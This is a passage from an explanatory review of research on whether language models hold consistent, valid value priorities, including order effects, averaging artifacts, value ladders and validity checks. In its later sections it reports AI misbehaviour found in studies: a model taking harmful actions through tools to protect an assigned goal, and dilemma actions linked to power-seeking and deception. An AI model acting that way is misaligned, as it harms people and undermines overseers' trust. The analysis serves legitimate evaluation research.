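
### When the order of the sentences changes

Reversing the order of the two sentences changed the ranking, or the loops that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases, where a case is one model's answers to one block. This is the study's most damaging result, but the amount of change varied widely across those 26 cases.

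In 14 of the 30 cases, the model had a ranking in both orders, so the two rankings can be compared pair by pair. In nine of these cases, all from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the two rankings differed in at most three of the 21 pairs, and in two cases they were identical. In the other five, from Grok, Gemini and Llama, 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs were reversed.

For example, when the most severe block was shown in the original order, Grok ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst of the seven acts and the US ambassador's joke about Americans as the least bad. In the reversed order, it ranked the joke as the worst and the man as the least bad. Grok also passed the decisive test in the reversed order, choosing the joke as worse than each other act at least 90 percent of the time.

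A pair reverses only when the model gives the same number, 1 or 2, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as expressing indifference. If that were true here, Grok would be indifferent between nearly all seven acts, which is hard to believe given what the acts are. A strong position bias could also explain the pattern. Mixing up which sentence was number 1 during the analysis would produce near-mirror images too, and other researchers can check for this error because the raw probabilities are public. Until the pattern is explained, the results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are better evidence of how much order affects a model that does have a ranking.

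### How averaging produces a shared ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, as studies of moral judgment often do. Four of the five models now passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. Their rankings were almost the same, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 individual sets had. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, meaning that the averaging created the structure.

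An average can produce a ranking that the respondent never used, as this small example shows. Each figure is the probability that the respondent chooses the first value in a pair.

| | Honesty over care | Care over privacy | Honesty over privacy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Care, honesty, privacy |
| Second scenario | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Honesty, privacy, care |
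| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Honesty, care, privacy |

Averaging also makes the mixture test easier to pass, because when a model's choices favour opposite options in different sets, the averages move towards 50 percent. If every pair were at exactly 50 percent, an equal mixture of all possible rankings would fit perfectly.

Gemini's average ranking is a misleading summary of its choices. Six of its 12 sets fit a ranking, and three of those six put at least 18 of the 21 pairs in the opposite order to the average. GPT-5.2's average ranking is a fair summary of its choices. The paper states that this ranking matches none of GPT-5.2's individual sets, but the detailed results show exactly that ranking in the fourth block, in both orders. GPT-5.2's other rankings differ from the average in at most six pairs, mostly because sanctity's position changes.

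Averaging can also destroy structure. None of Llama's individual sets of choices had more than five loops, but its averaged choices had 11, more than the eight or nine that coin flips would produce.

The agreement among the four models may reflect how severe the acts are, the problem discussed earlier, more than shared moral priorities. Human ratings of wrongness, averaged over the six blocks, are highest for physical care, followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini matches this order in 18 of 21 pairs, while DeepSeek's matches in 17 and Grok's in 16.

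### Value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues argued in June 2026 that a utility scale fitted to a fixed list of outcomes proves little, because one can fit a scale to almost any set of choices. They tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If it prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. One ladder, shown in Ajayi and colleagues' slides, runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. The researchers compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, or about 420,000 questions per model.

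Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for the happiness ladder against the alligator was not strictly monotonic, because the model's chance of choosing happiness fell at two of the six steps. Across 16 model versions, an average of 59.5 percent of curves were strictly monotonic. The models understood the ladders, since they chose the better version 97.3 percent of the time when they compared two steps directly.

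The table shows the share of curves that passed for the six models that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models considerably more coherent, and the weakest of them gained the most. It made little difference to Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less coherent with it. The evidence that reasoning improves coherence therefore comes mainly from one family of models.

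### How strict is the ladder test?

A curve fails if the win rate dips even slightly anywhere in its seven steps. If a model's true chances of choosing two neighbouring steps were 50 and 55 percent, and the 20 answers for each step varied independently, the measured win rate would still fall between them about a third of the time. The answers probably varied much less than that, because the researchers used a temperature of 0, where ten repeats in the same order should be nearly identical. Most dips are therefore more likely to come from the wording of a step or from position bias than from random variation.

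The slides describe a dip as a cycle, but it is one only if the win rate crosses 50 percent. If the win rate against the alligator falls from 60 percent for the worse version to 40 percent for the better one, the model prefers the better version to the worse one, the worse one to the alligator, and the alligator to the better one. If it falls from 90 to 80 percent, both versions still beat the alligator, and the choices fit a ranking. That smaller dip still violates strong stochastic transitivity, a strict standard that many respondents with a clear ranking also fail. Because the share of curves that fail includes dips that aren't cycles, it can't be compared with the figures of 1 or 2 percent from the other studies.

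The test is lenient in one respect, because a completely flat curve passes. A model that always prefers saving a life to receiving a horse, however good the horse, is coherent, but the ladder barely tests that coherence. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1 percent, but only 58.0 percent of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22 percent of its curves passed without one. Part of its lead may come from preferences so lopsided that no step on the ladder could change them.

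The lowest score has a similar problem. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, passed on just 10.1 percent of curves, and Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence that later training makes a model more coherent. But they scored this model from its probabilities and the others by counting answers. Counts from twenty answers often tie, and ties pass. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip fails. On a less strict measure of how closely a rising curve can fit the data, the base model scored 0.964, better than all but one of the other 15.

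That more lenient measure averaged 0.932 across all the models, where 1 is a perfect match. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a statement's place on the ladder helped predict held-out choices for about 95 percent of ladders. In these results, the models usually responded in the right direction when an outcome improved, with frequent local exceptions.

The exceptions may be more common for some subjects than others. With reasoning on, an average of 89 percent of curves about life and species passed, compared with 39 percent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing moral disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but the two categories contain only four and three ladders respectively, so a few awkwardly worded steps could explain the gap.

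### Dilemmas that build on earlier answers

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, tested whether models keep the same priorities as a story becomes more serious. They used GPT-4o to write 3,302 dilemmas with five steps each. In one example, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet. A stranger claims it but doesn't seem to recognize it, and later pulls out a knife. At each step, nine models chose between two actions after seeing the previous steps and their own answers to them. Three language models had labelled each action with one of six values, such as care or loyalty.

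Most models kept roughly the same order throughout: care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty, loyalty. The strength of their preferences changed more. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Preferences within some pairs reversed. Llama 3 70B chose authority over liberty 62 percent of the time at the first step and 33 percent at the last.

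These changes aren't necessarily inconsistencies, because the situation at the last step is different and the stakes are higher. A reversal also can't be attributed to the new facts alone, since the models had seen their own earlier choices. Some pairs may also be rare. Only 1,115 of the 33,020 actions were labeled "sanctity", so a large swing between sanctity and loyalty could easily be noise.

Wu and colleagues also report that several models have non-transitive preferences, and conclude that these models imitate patterns in text instead of relying on stable principles. Their figures don't support the claim about non-transitive preferences. GPT-4o chose care over sanctity 61 percent of the time, sanctity over fairness 56 percent and care over fairness 53 percent. These choices fit the ranking care, sanctity, fairness. They also pass the mixture test, because 0.61 + 0.56 − 0.53 is 0.64,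 well below the limit of 1. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Air follow the same pattern. All three models do fail stricter standards, including the strong one. To meet that standard, GPT-4o would have to choose care over fairness at least 61 percent of the time.

Even these failures may arise only because each pair of values appears in different dilemmas. For example, the case for care may have been weaker in dilemmas that set it against fairness than in those that set it against sanctity. Fairness also ranks above sanctity overall for most models, although models chose sanctity in an average of 57 percent of direct conflicts between the two. The difference could depend on which other values each was compared with.

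### One ranking or several?

The low pass rate on the mixture test in the Missouri study seems to conflict with *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, where mixtures of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. That study included moral dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. It found loops in models' choices that seem very unlikely to be accidental. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

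The two results are compatible, even though every mixture that the statistical model in *Multiple latent orderings* can describe would pass the Missouri study's mixture test. *Multiple latent orderings* compares how well a mixture and a single ranking predict choices, while the Missouri study tests whether a mixture can match every choice probability exactly. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking does and still not match every probability.

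The number of rankings also varies widely between models. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while the best description of Qwen 3.6 35B used the equivalent of nearly three. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B was 4.9, but it is less reliable because in simulations the method had trouble recovering five rankings even when the data contained them. The researchers applied the method to human answers and got 2.6, so needing more than one ranking doesn't set models apart from groups of people.

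Models' numerical judgments appear to be less consistent than their choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six language models estimate preferences as numbers, such as how much a person would pay for an item. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, no single utility function could reproduce the numbers, and the inconsistencies were large. These estimates concern someone else's preferences on practical matters, so they provide little evidence about the models' own moral priorities. But they are another reason for caution about exchange rates, which also depend on magnitudes.

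### Disagreements that remain

Most of the conflict over loops comes from the choice of test. Studies that count loops directly find few of them, and the higher failure rates come from requiring a perfect set, an exact match or a curve without a dip. The studies do disagree about whether a model's ranking stays the same under changes that should not matter. Mazeika and colleagues found stable utilities when they changed the language, labels and phrasing, and they averaged the two orders of the options before looking for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues kept the orders separate and found that, in every block, three of their five models had no ranking that was consistent across the two orders. Averaging is appropriate for estimating an underlying preference, but it can't show that the model will act on that preference in a single conversation, where the options appear in only one order.

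It is also unsettled how much a model's size affects the coherence of its choices. Mazeika and colleagues compared very small models with much larger ones and found that coherence clearly increased with size. Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend among recent models. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small, much older Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Both findings could be right if coherence improves quickly as small models get larger and then levels off. The results in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fit this explanation, since the utilities predicted the choices of Qwen3.5-9B as well as those of the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 (93.6 and 93.4 percent). Developers also often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

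The Missouri study did not test whether reasoning would make its models more consistent, which would have required repeated sampling instead of first-word probabilities. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026. The most capable ones in the Missouri and ladder studies were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all released earlier that year or before. GPT-5.2 was already much more consistent than the other four models in the Missouri study, so newer systems may contradict themselves less often. But in the ladder study, the more capable model was not always the more consistent one.

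## Whether consistent priorities are valid ones

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, asked people to weigh the features of jobs they might take. With one method, 36 of 373 people gave perfectly consistent answers, and all 36 had judged every feature equally important. Some of them may have meant it, but judging everything equal is also a quick way to finish a questionnaire. A consistency index gives both kinds of respondent a perfect score because it only compares the answers with one another. Checking whether the answers are valid requires comparing them with something else.

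### What to compare the answers with

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same thing. For example, a respondent who rates honesty as more important than privacy should also give honesty more points when dividing 100 points between the two. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts what the respondent does later, such as which reply an assistant sends to the father. A result has external validity if it holds outside the study, for other people or in real decisions.

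Each kind of evidence has limits. Two methods can agree because they share a flaw, such as rewarding whatever answer sounds virtuous. A ranking can predict answers to similar questions but not actions. An accurate measurement can also differ from an outside standard because the respondent's values differ from that standard. Nobody can directly check how much someone values honesty, so the case for a measurement has to rest on several imperfect comparisons.

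### Five ways to weigh the same jobs

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran their experiment online with 407 people, most of them students. Each person named three jobs they might realistically take, chose two to five features such as salary or job security, and rated the jobs on each. They then weighted the features with five methods in random order. For the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), some people used Saaty's usual scale and others used a "balanced" scale, which gives smaller numbers to the same phrases. The last column of the table shows how many times as much weight people gave to their most important feature as to the next one. The ranges cover averages for different groups of respondents.

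| Method | What the respondent does | Ratio of the top two weights |
|---|---|---|
| AHP, usual scale | Says how much more important one feature is than another | 3.8 to 3.9 |
| AHP, balanced scale | Chooses from the same phrases, with smaller numbers | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Direct weighting | Gives each feature any number | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| SMART | Gives the least important feature 10 points and the others more | 1.5 to 1.8 |
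| Swing weighting | Gives 100 points to the most desirable improvement and fewer to the others | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Tradeoff weighting | Adjusts one of two imaginary jobs until both are equally good | 1.4 to 1.6 |

All five methods put the same job first for 281 people (69 percent) and gave the same full ranking for 227 (56 percent). This is far better than chance, but some of the agreement comes from the ratings of the jobs, which each person gave only once. A job that scores well on most features wins under almost any weights. When Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen calculated weights using only the order of the features, the top job still matched each non-AHP method's result for 76 to 78 percent of people. Agreement on the best option is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

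Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think the weights differed because each method leads people to use certain numbers. In swing weighting, 62 percent of people used only multiples of ten. Someone weighting two features might give them 100 and 80, then give a third 50. The ratio between the largest and smallest weights would rise from 1.25 to 2 just because the list is longer. With AHP, people seem to have chosen a phrase and ignored its number. "Strongly more important" meant 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on the balanced one, yet people chose it about equally often (22 and 18 percent of judgments). They may have used the numbers mainly to rank the features.

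The scale also affected consistency. For people comparing five features, average inconsistency was 0.34 to 0.39 on the usual scale and 0.22 to 0.33 on the balanced one, where 0 is perfectly consistent. People used much the same phrases on both scales and only the numbers behind them changed, so the improvement in consistency could not show that the balanced scale is better. It may well be, since an earlier experiment by Pöyhönen and colleagues found that it gave more accurate results. A researcher can test a language model for the same effect by attaching different numbers to the same phrases.

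### The most consistent method was not the most valid

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested consistency and validity in the same study. They had 200 people use four methods to weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. The methods were swing weighting, tradeoff weighting, the ratio method (people say how many times more important one attribute is than another) and pricing out (people say how much money an improvement is worth).

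One study measured internal consistency by checking whether a person's numbers agreed with their rankings within the same method. It assessed convergent validity by comparing the weights from different methods, and external validity by comparing the weights with those of managers at the US Department of Energy.

The ratio and swing methods were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with each other, but their weights did not match the managers' well. Pricing out disagreed with the other three methods and came closest to the managers' weights. Choosing a method by consistency or by agreement with the others would have meant rejecting the one that best matched the outside standard.

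That standard is open to question, because the priorities of a person who cared more about safety than the managers did would look less valid even if the method had measured them perfectly. However, such disagreement should affect all four methods about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why pricing out came closest.

Tradeoff weighting was the least consistent method, but Borcherding and colleagues still recommended it. They suggested helping people correct their answers as they go and using it alongside pricing out.

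### Importance without stakes

As Salo and Hämäläinen argued, a ratio between two values should compare specific changes. Decision analysts usually score options on each attribute from 0 for the worst level among the options to 1 for the best. The attribute's weight is therefore the value of moving from the worst level to the best, so it should change when those levels change.

Suppose someone is choosing between jobs that pay 3,000 to 4,000 a month and have commutes of 20 to 60 minutes. They value the full increase in pay as much as the full reduction in commuting time, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Then the best-paid job is withdrawn, and the remaining jobs pay 3,000 to 3,250. If every extra 250 is worth the same, the full increase in pay is now worth a quarter as much, and the weights should be 0.2 for pay and 0.8 for commuting time. A person who still answers 0.5 and 0.5 is treating an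 extra 250 a month as equal to 40 minutes off the commute.

Decision analysts call this failure to adjust range insensitivity. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite an experiment by von Nitzsch and Weber in which people using SMART were particularly insensitive to ranges. Fischer found the same problem with direct weighting, while swing and tradeoff weights responded better to ranges. Stating the range may not be enough to prevent the problem. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed the ranges to only some of their AHP respondents, but the weights were no different. Since everyone saw the ranges in the other four methods, either both AHP groups took them into account or both ignored them.

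*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of someone who sincerely says that a high salary is their most important goal, but would refuse a job that pays 10 Finnish marks more and is worse in every other way. Their statement doesn't show how they would choose.

The question "Is honesty more important than privacy?" has the same problem because it gives no range. A respondent who imagines a doctor lying about a diagnosis and a neighbour mentioning someone's birthday may put honesty first, while one who imagines a white lie and a leaked medical record may put privacy first. The two might still agree completely about what to tell the father. A respondent who imagines the same cases every time can be perfectly consistent, but the resulting weights would apply only to those cases, which the researcher never sees.

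The researcher can ask a better question by using swing weighting. The researcher describes a reply that is false, leaves the father frightened and reveals his daughter's secret, then asks which of these faults the respondent would most like to correct. The respondent gives that correction 100 points and scores the other two relative to it. The researcher can then make the secret more serious, for example by replacing the lost job with a medical diagnosis, and check that privacy gains weight.

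The same habits with numbers help to explain splitting bias, in which an attribute's total weight grows when it is split into parts. Pöyhönen attributes this to people using numbers mainly to express an order, and to the weights having to sum to 1. For example, someone might give honesty 100 points, care 80 and privacy 60. If the researcher splits care in two and the person still goes down in steps of 20, honesty gets 100, the two parts of care get 80 and 60, and privacy gets 40. Care's total weight rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

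Earlier studies inferred this bias from averages over large groups, which don't show whether any one person has it. Pöyhönen found experimentally that individuals' weights do change when the list changes, and that learning how the method works can reduce the bias. A list that includes truthfulness and transparency but only one kind of care will therefore tend to favour honesty.

### Do people prefer the repaired answers?

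If contradictions in people's comparisons are mistakes, removing them should produce a ranking that people say represents their preferences better. *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009) tested this with graduate students. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, by Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, 18 students ranked cars with AHP, and an algorithm then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better.

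A majority of 18 could be as few as ten, which could easily happen by chance. The result may also depend on the algorithm, and the students might have preferred corrections they had made themselves. Still, the experiment does not support automatic repair, the kind of correction software usually makes.

In *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2018), staff and students at a university ranked five campus coffee shops, compared them on six criteria using a decision tool, saw the tool's ranking and then gave a final ranking. Each participant received a £10 voucher for a shop chosen from their first ranking or the tool's, so careless answers could leave them with a voucher for a shop they liked less. Ishizaka and Siraj counted the tool as helpful mainly when the final ranking was closer to the tool's than to the participant's first one.

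Of the 45 people who used AHP and reported their consistency ratio (CR), only eight had a CR below Saaty's limit of 0.1. Inconsistency had no significant effect on whether the tool helped, and Ishizaka and Siraj conclude that their results "experimentally invalidate" the limit. This conclusion is too strong, because the test included only 34 people, and only three of them had a CR below 0.1. The tool helped two of those three and 20 of the other 31. If the limit is raised to 0.3, 28 people count as consistent, and the tool helped 19 of them and three of the other six. The consistent group did slightly better at all five limits that Ishizaka and Siraj tried, but the groups were too small to show whether this was more than chance.

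Five of the eight most consistent people are also missing from that comparison. Ishizaka and Siraj excluded people whose first, computed and final rankings were identical, because they could not tell whether the tool had helped them. Some of the missing five may have been excluded for this reason. If consistency mattered, we would expect consistent judgments to reproduce the ranking a person already held, so the test may leave out people whose results support that view.

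Some participants used MACBETH, which calculates a result only when the judgments are consistent. It helped 25 people and failed to help 13. AHP, which accepts inconsistent judgments, helped 31 and failed to help 13. Requiring consistency therefore had no visible benefit, although MACBETH also uses a different scale.

"Helpful" may partly mean persuasive, since people saw the tool's ranking before giving their final one. Both experiments involved everyday choices in which a contradiction does little harm. A contradiction between honesty and privacy in medical advice could matter far more, so the experiments don't show that contradictions are harmless. Still, a researcher who repairs a set of judgments needs separate evidence that the result is closer to what the respondent wants.

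### Do models' rankings hold up in other formats?

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *LitmusValues*, measured models' priorities in two ways. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstract questions about 16 values, such as "Which is more important to uphold: truthfulness or care?" They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has exaggerated the results of an experimental drug, and reporting it would end treatment for terminally ill children. If the model chooses to report it, truthfulness wins against protection. They converted these wins into Elo ratings.

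The models' abstract rankings were stable but didn't match their choices in the dilemmas. When Chiu and colleagues added definitions of the values, each model's abstract ranking barely changed (correlations of 0.976 and 0.991). Its correlation with the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, though with only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Both models ranked privacy 14th in the abstract and first in the dilemmas. One possible reason is that the abstract question leaves out the stakes, while a dilemma describes whose privacy is at risk and what could happen. Mahajan and colleagues found that the match can be much closer when models are allowed to decline to choose between abstract values.

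The choices in the dilemmas, which Chiu and colleagues call "revealed preferences", are still answers about imagined situations. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. Their system, ConflictScope, takes a list of values and generates scenarios in which two of them conflict. A language model then writes a message as a user in that situation, and the model under test replies freely. In these replies, the models supported protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as the user's autonomy more, than they did in their multiple-choice answers.

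Repeating the multiple-choice test would not reveal this shift, because a model could give the same answers every time. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot treats its users should give more weight to the free replies. In a free reply, the model can also respond in ways the multiple-choice test excludes, such as helping with part of a request and warning about the rest, so some of the shift may come from having more options.

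The length of a reply may matter too. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short decisions on everyday dilemmas with long replies containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The value preferences in the two formats correlated weakly for all five families of small models they tested, though training the models to follow instructions strengthened the correlation somewhat. Nair and Wang measured preferences in the long replies indirectly, by telling models to present the arguments for their most preferred values first and then inferring the preferences from the order. A model that puts its arguments in a conventional order would therefore look inconsistent even if its decisions never changed.

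Telling a model which values to put first has a limited effect. When Liu and colleagues added a detailed ranking to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), the models' behaviour matched that ranking 14 percent better. Mahajan and colleagues report that this gain was about 23 percent for a list of three values and 4 percent for six. In their own tests, they gave each model its own stated ranking of 16 values. This rarely brought its choices in dilemmas closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it.

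### Predicting risky behaviour

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether value rankings could give early warning of dangerous behaviour. They first calculated a relative risk for each value:

RR = P(risky behaviour | the action serves the value) / P(risky behaviour | it does not)

Actions that served truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely as other actions to involve seeking power, while actions that served creativity were 2.89 times as likely. Actions that served care were 1.98 times as likely to violate privacy and 1.69 times as likely to involve deception. This fits the father's case, where a comforting reply may be a lie or expose a secret.

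These figures describe associations within the same set of dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, named the values behind each action and identified the risks. The model is unlikely to label an action as both truthful and deceptive, so part of the association follows from what the words mean.

HarmBench is a better test because it is separate from the dilemmas. It measures whether models help with harmful requests, such as those about cybercrime or biological weapons. Across 28 models, higher ratings for privacy, truthfulness and respect correlated with safer behavior on HarmBench (0.40 to 0.51), while higher ratings for care, learning and sustainability correlated with less safe behavior (−0.48 to −0.55).

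This is modest evidence of predictive validity. Only the correlation for sustainability would remain significant after a standard correction for testing 16 values at once. The 28 models include several versions from the same families, so they are not 28 independent data points. A third factor could also explain the pattern, since developers who train a model more thoroughly to refuse harmful requests may also train it to protect privacy. In that case, the ratings might identify safer models without causing or explaining their behaviour.

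A smaller test had mixed results. In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, Tim checked whether rankings from single questions predicted how four models behaved in longer conversations. Across 20 pairs of values, the predictions were right more often than chance. Tim also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to each model's highest-ranked values, but this generally did not make the models more likely to comply. A model may refuse certain requests whichever values the user appeals to.

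### When a preference doesn't change behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) challenges the validity of consistent priorities more directly. The seven models it tested had very coherent preferences between outcomes, as the previous section described. The researchers asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry when a highly ranked outcome was at stake and another when a low-ranked one was. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing what was at stake.

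Across 8,400 pairs, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Models did no better work when the prompt offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

The judges could recognize better work. Entries won 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its win rate to 61.2 percent. Entries for harmful causes won 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no stated cause, so models sometimes respond to what a sponsor would fund.

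Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model, and the evidence supports them for this kind of task. But a preference can be genuine without affecting effort. A good translator works equally hard for clients they like and dislike, and developers may want the same from a model. The experiment shows that the rankings don't predict the quality of a model's writing, but they could still predict which of two outcomes a model would bring about if it could choose. Zhou and Ackerman note that Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences did affect their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

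*Value Leakage* (2026) measured persistence instead of quality and found a link between preferences and effort. The researchers told models to send money to recipients with a tool that always returned an error, then counted the attempts. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two results are compatible because writing well and trying again are different kinds of effort, and the models and preferences also differed.

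### How far a pairwise scale can reach

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied both the simple comparisons and the actions of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be more severe, then fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to each set of answers. The scales matched the direction of 99 percent of the comparisons between goals and 98 percent of those between harms.

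The researchers then combined 14 goals and 18 harms into 252 conflicts, in which the model had to do the harm or lose the goal. Together, the two scales explained about 56 percent of the variation in its choices on conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 23 percent for goals alone and 30 percent for harms alone. This is good evidence of predictive validity, because no earlier question had set a goal against a harm. But a nearly perfect ranking can still miss much of the variation. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each goal and harm directly from the conflicts, they explained 81 percent.

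When the model had chosen the harmful option and then had to act through a software tool, it took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time. When it had chosen to refuse, it took the harmful action about 3 percent of the time. However, the earlier choice was still visible in the conversation, so the model may simply have been following its previous answer.

The results changed when Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into more realistic settings. A fictional story made the model more likely to refuse but roughly preserved the order of the conflicts, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The model's next action was harmful 48 percent of the time when it described the action in a sentence and 74 percent of the time when it had to use a tool. In a simulated mailbox, the rate was 45 percent if the prompt stated the conflict and the harmful solution, and 3 percent if the model had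 to discover both by reading messages. In 84 percent of the runs where it had to discover them, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the low rate does not mean that it usually refused.

For this model, simple comparisons predicted fairly well which conflicts were riskiest, but they predicted poorly how often harm would occur. Newer models may differ, since this is a single, fairly old one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. It used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the final rounds of games, and the predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves.

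### Checks to run beside a consistency index

These checks can be run on a short list of values, and a model's priorities can fail any of them even when the CR is 0 or there are no circular triads.

1. **Use a second method.** If the first method asked for grades from 1 to 9, the second could use swing weighting or free replies. If the order agrees and the weights don't, report only the order.
2. **Change the stakes.** Make one violation more serious and leave the other alone. The more serious violation should become harder to accept. If the answers don't move, the respondent may be reacting to the names of the values.
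3. **Look for effortless consistency.** Count the respondents, or runs of a model, that gave every pair the same grade. Then split one value in two and see whether its total weight grows.
4. **Try to recover a known priority.** Tell a model to put privacy above honesty and repeat the comparisons. With only two or three values, the measured order should usually change. If it doesn't, look at the model's free replies to find out whether it ignored the instruction or the method failed to detect the change.
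5. **Predict something that has consequences.** In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Write down the predictions before collecting the behaviour, and include a change that should certainly have an effect, as Zhou and Ackerman did with their instructions to try harder. Without it, a failed prediction could just mean that the test was too insensitive to detect anything.

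## How consistent human annotators are

People who judge model outputs for training can contradict themselves. An annotator might score the same reply 90 on Monday and 40 on Thursday, and a reward model is then trained on both scores. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such scores don't reflect any preference, and that developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them.

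### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four kinds. In each example below, one person scored the same reply more than once on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Kind of answer | What produces it | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
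| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated so weakly over time that many people seemed to be answering at random. Later work suggested that people answer such questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the results change sharply when a survey includes "I don't know" as an option.

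Psychologists have also found that people often work out a preference only when asked. Some choose A over B and then give B the higher score. Many react differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent death rate, although the two are the same. Answers like these still carry some information, unlike non-attitudes, where there is no preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can reasonably train on it.

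### Different scores for similar items

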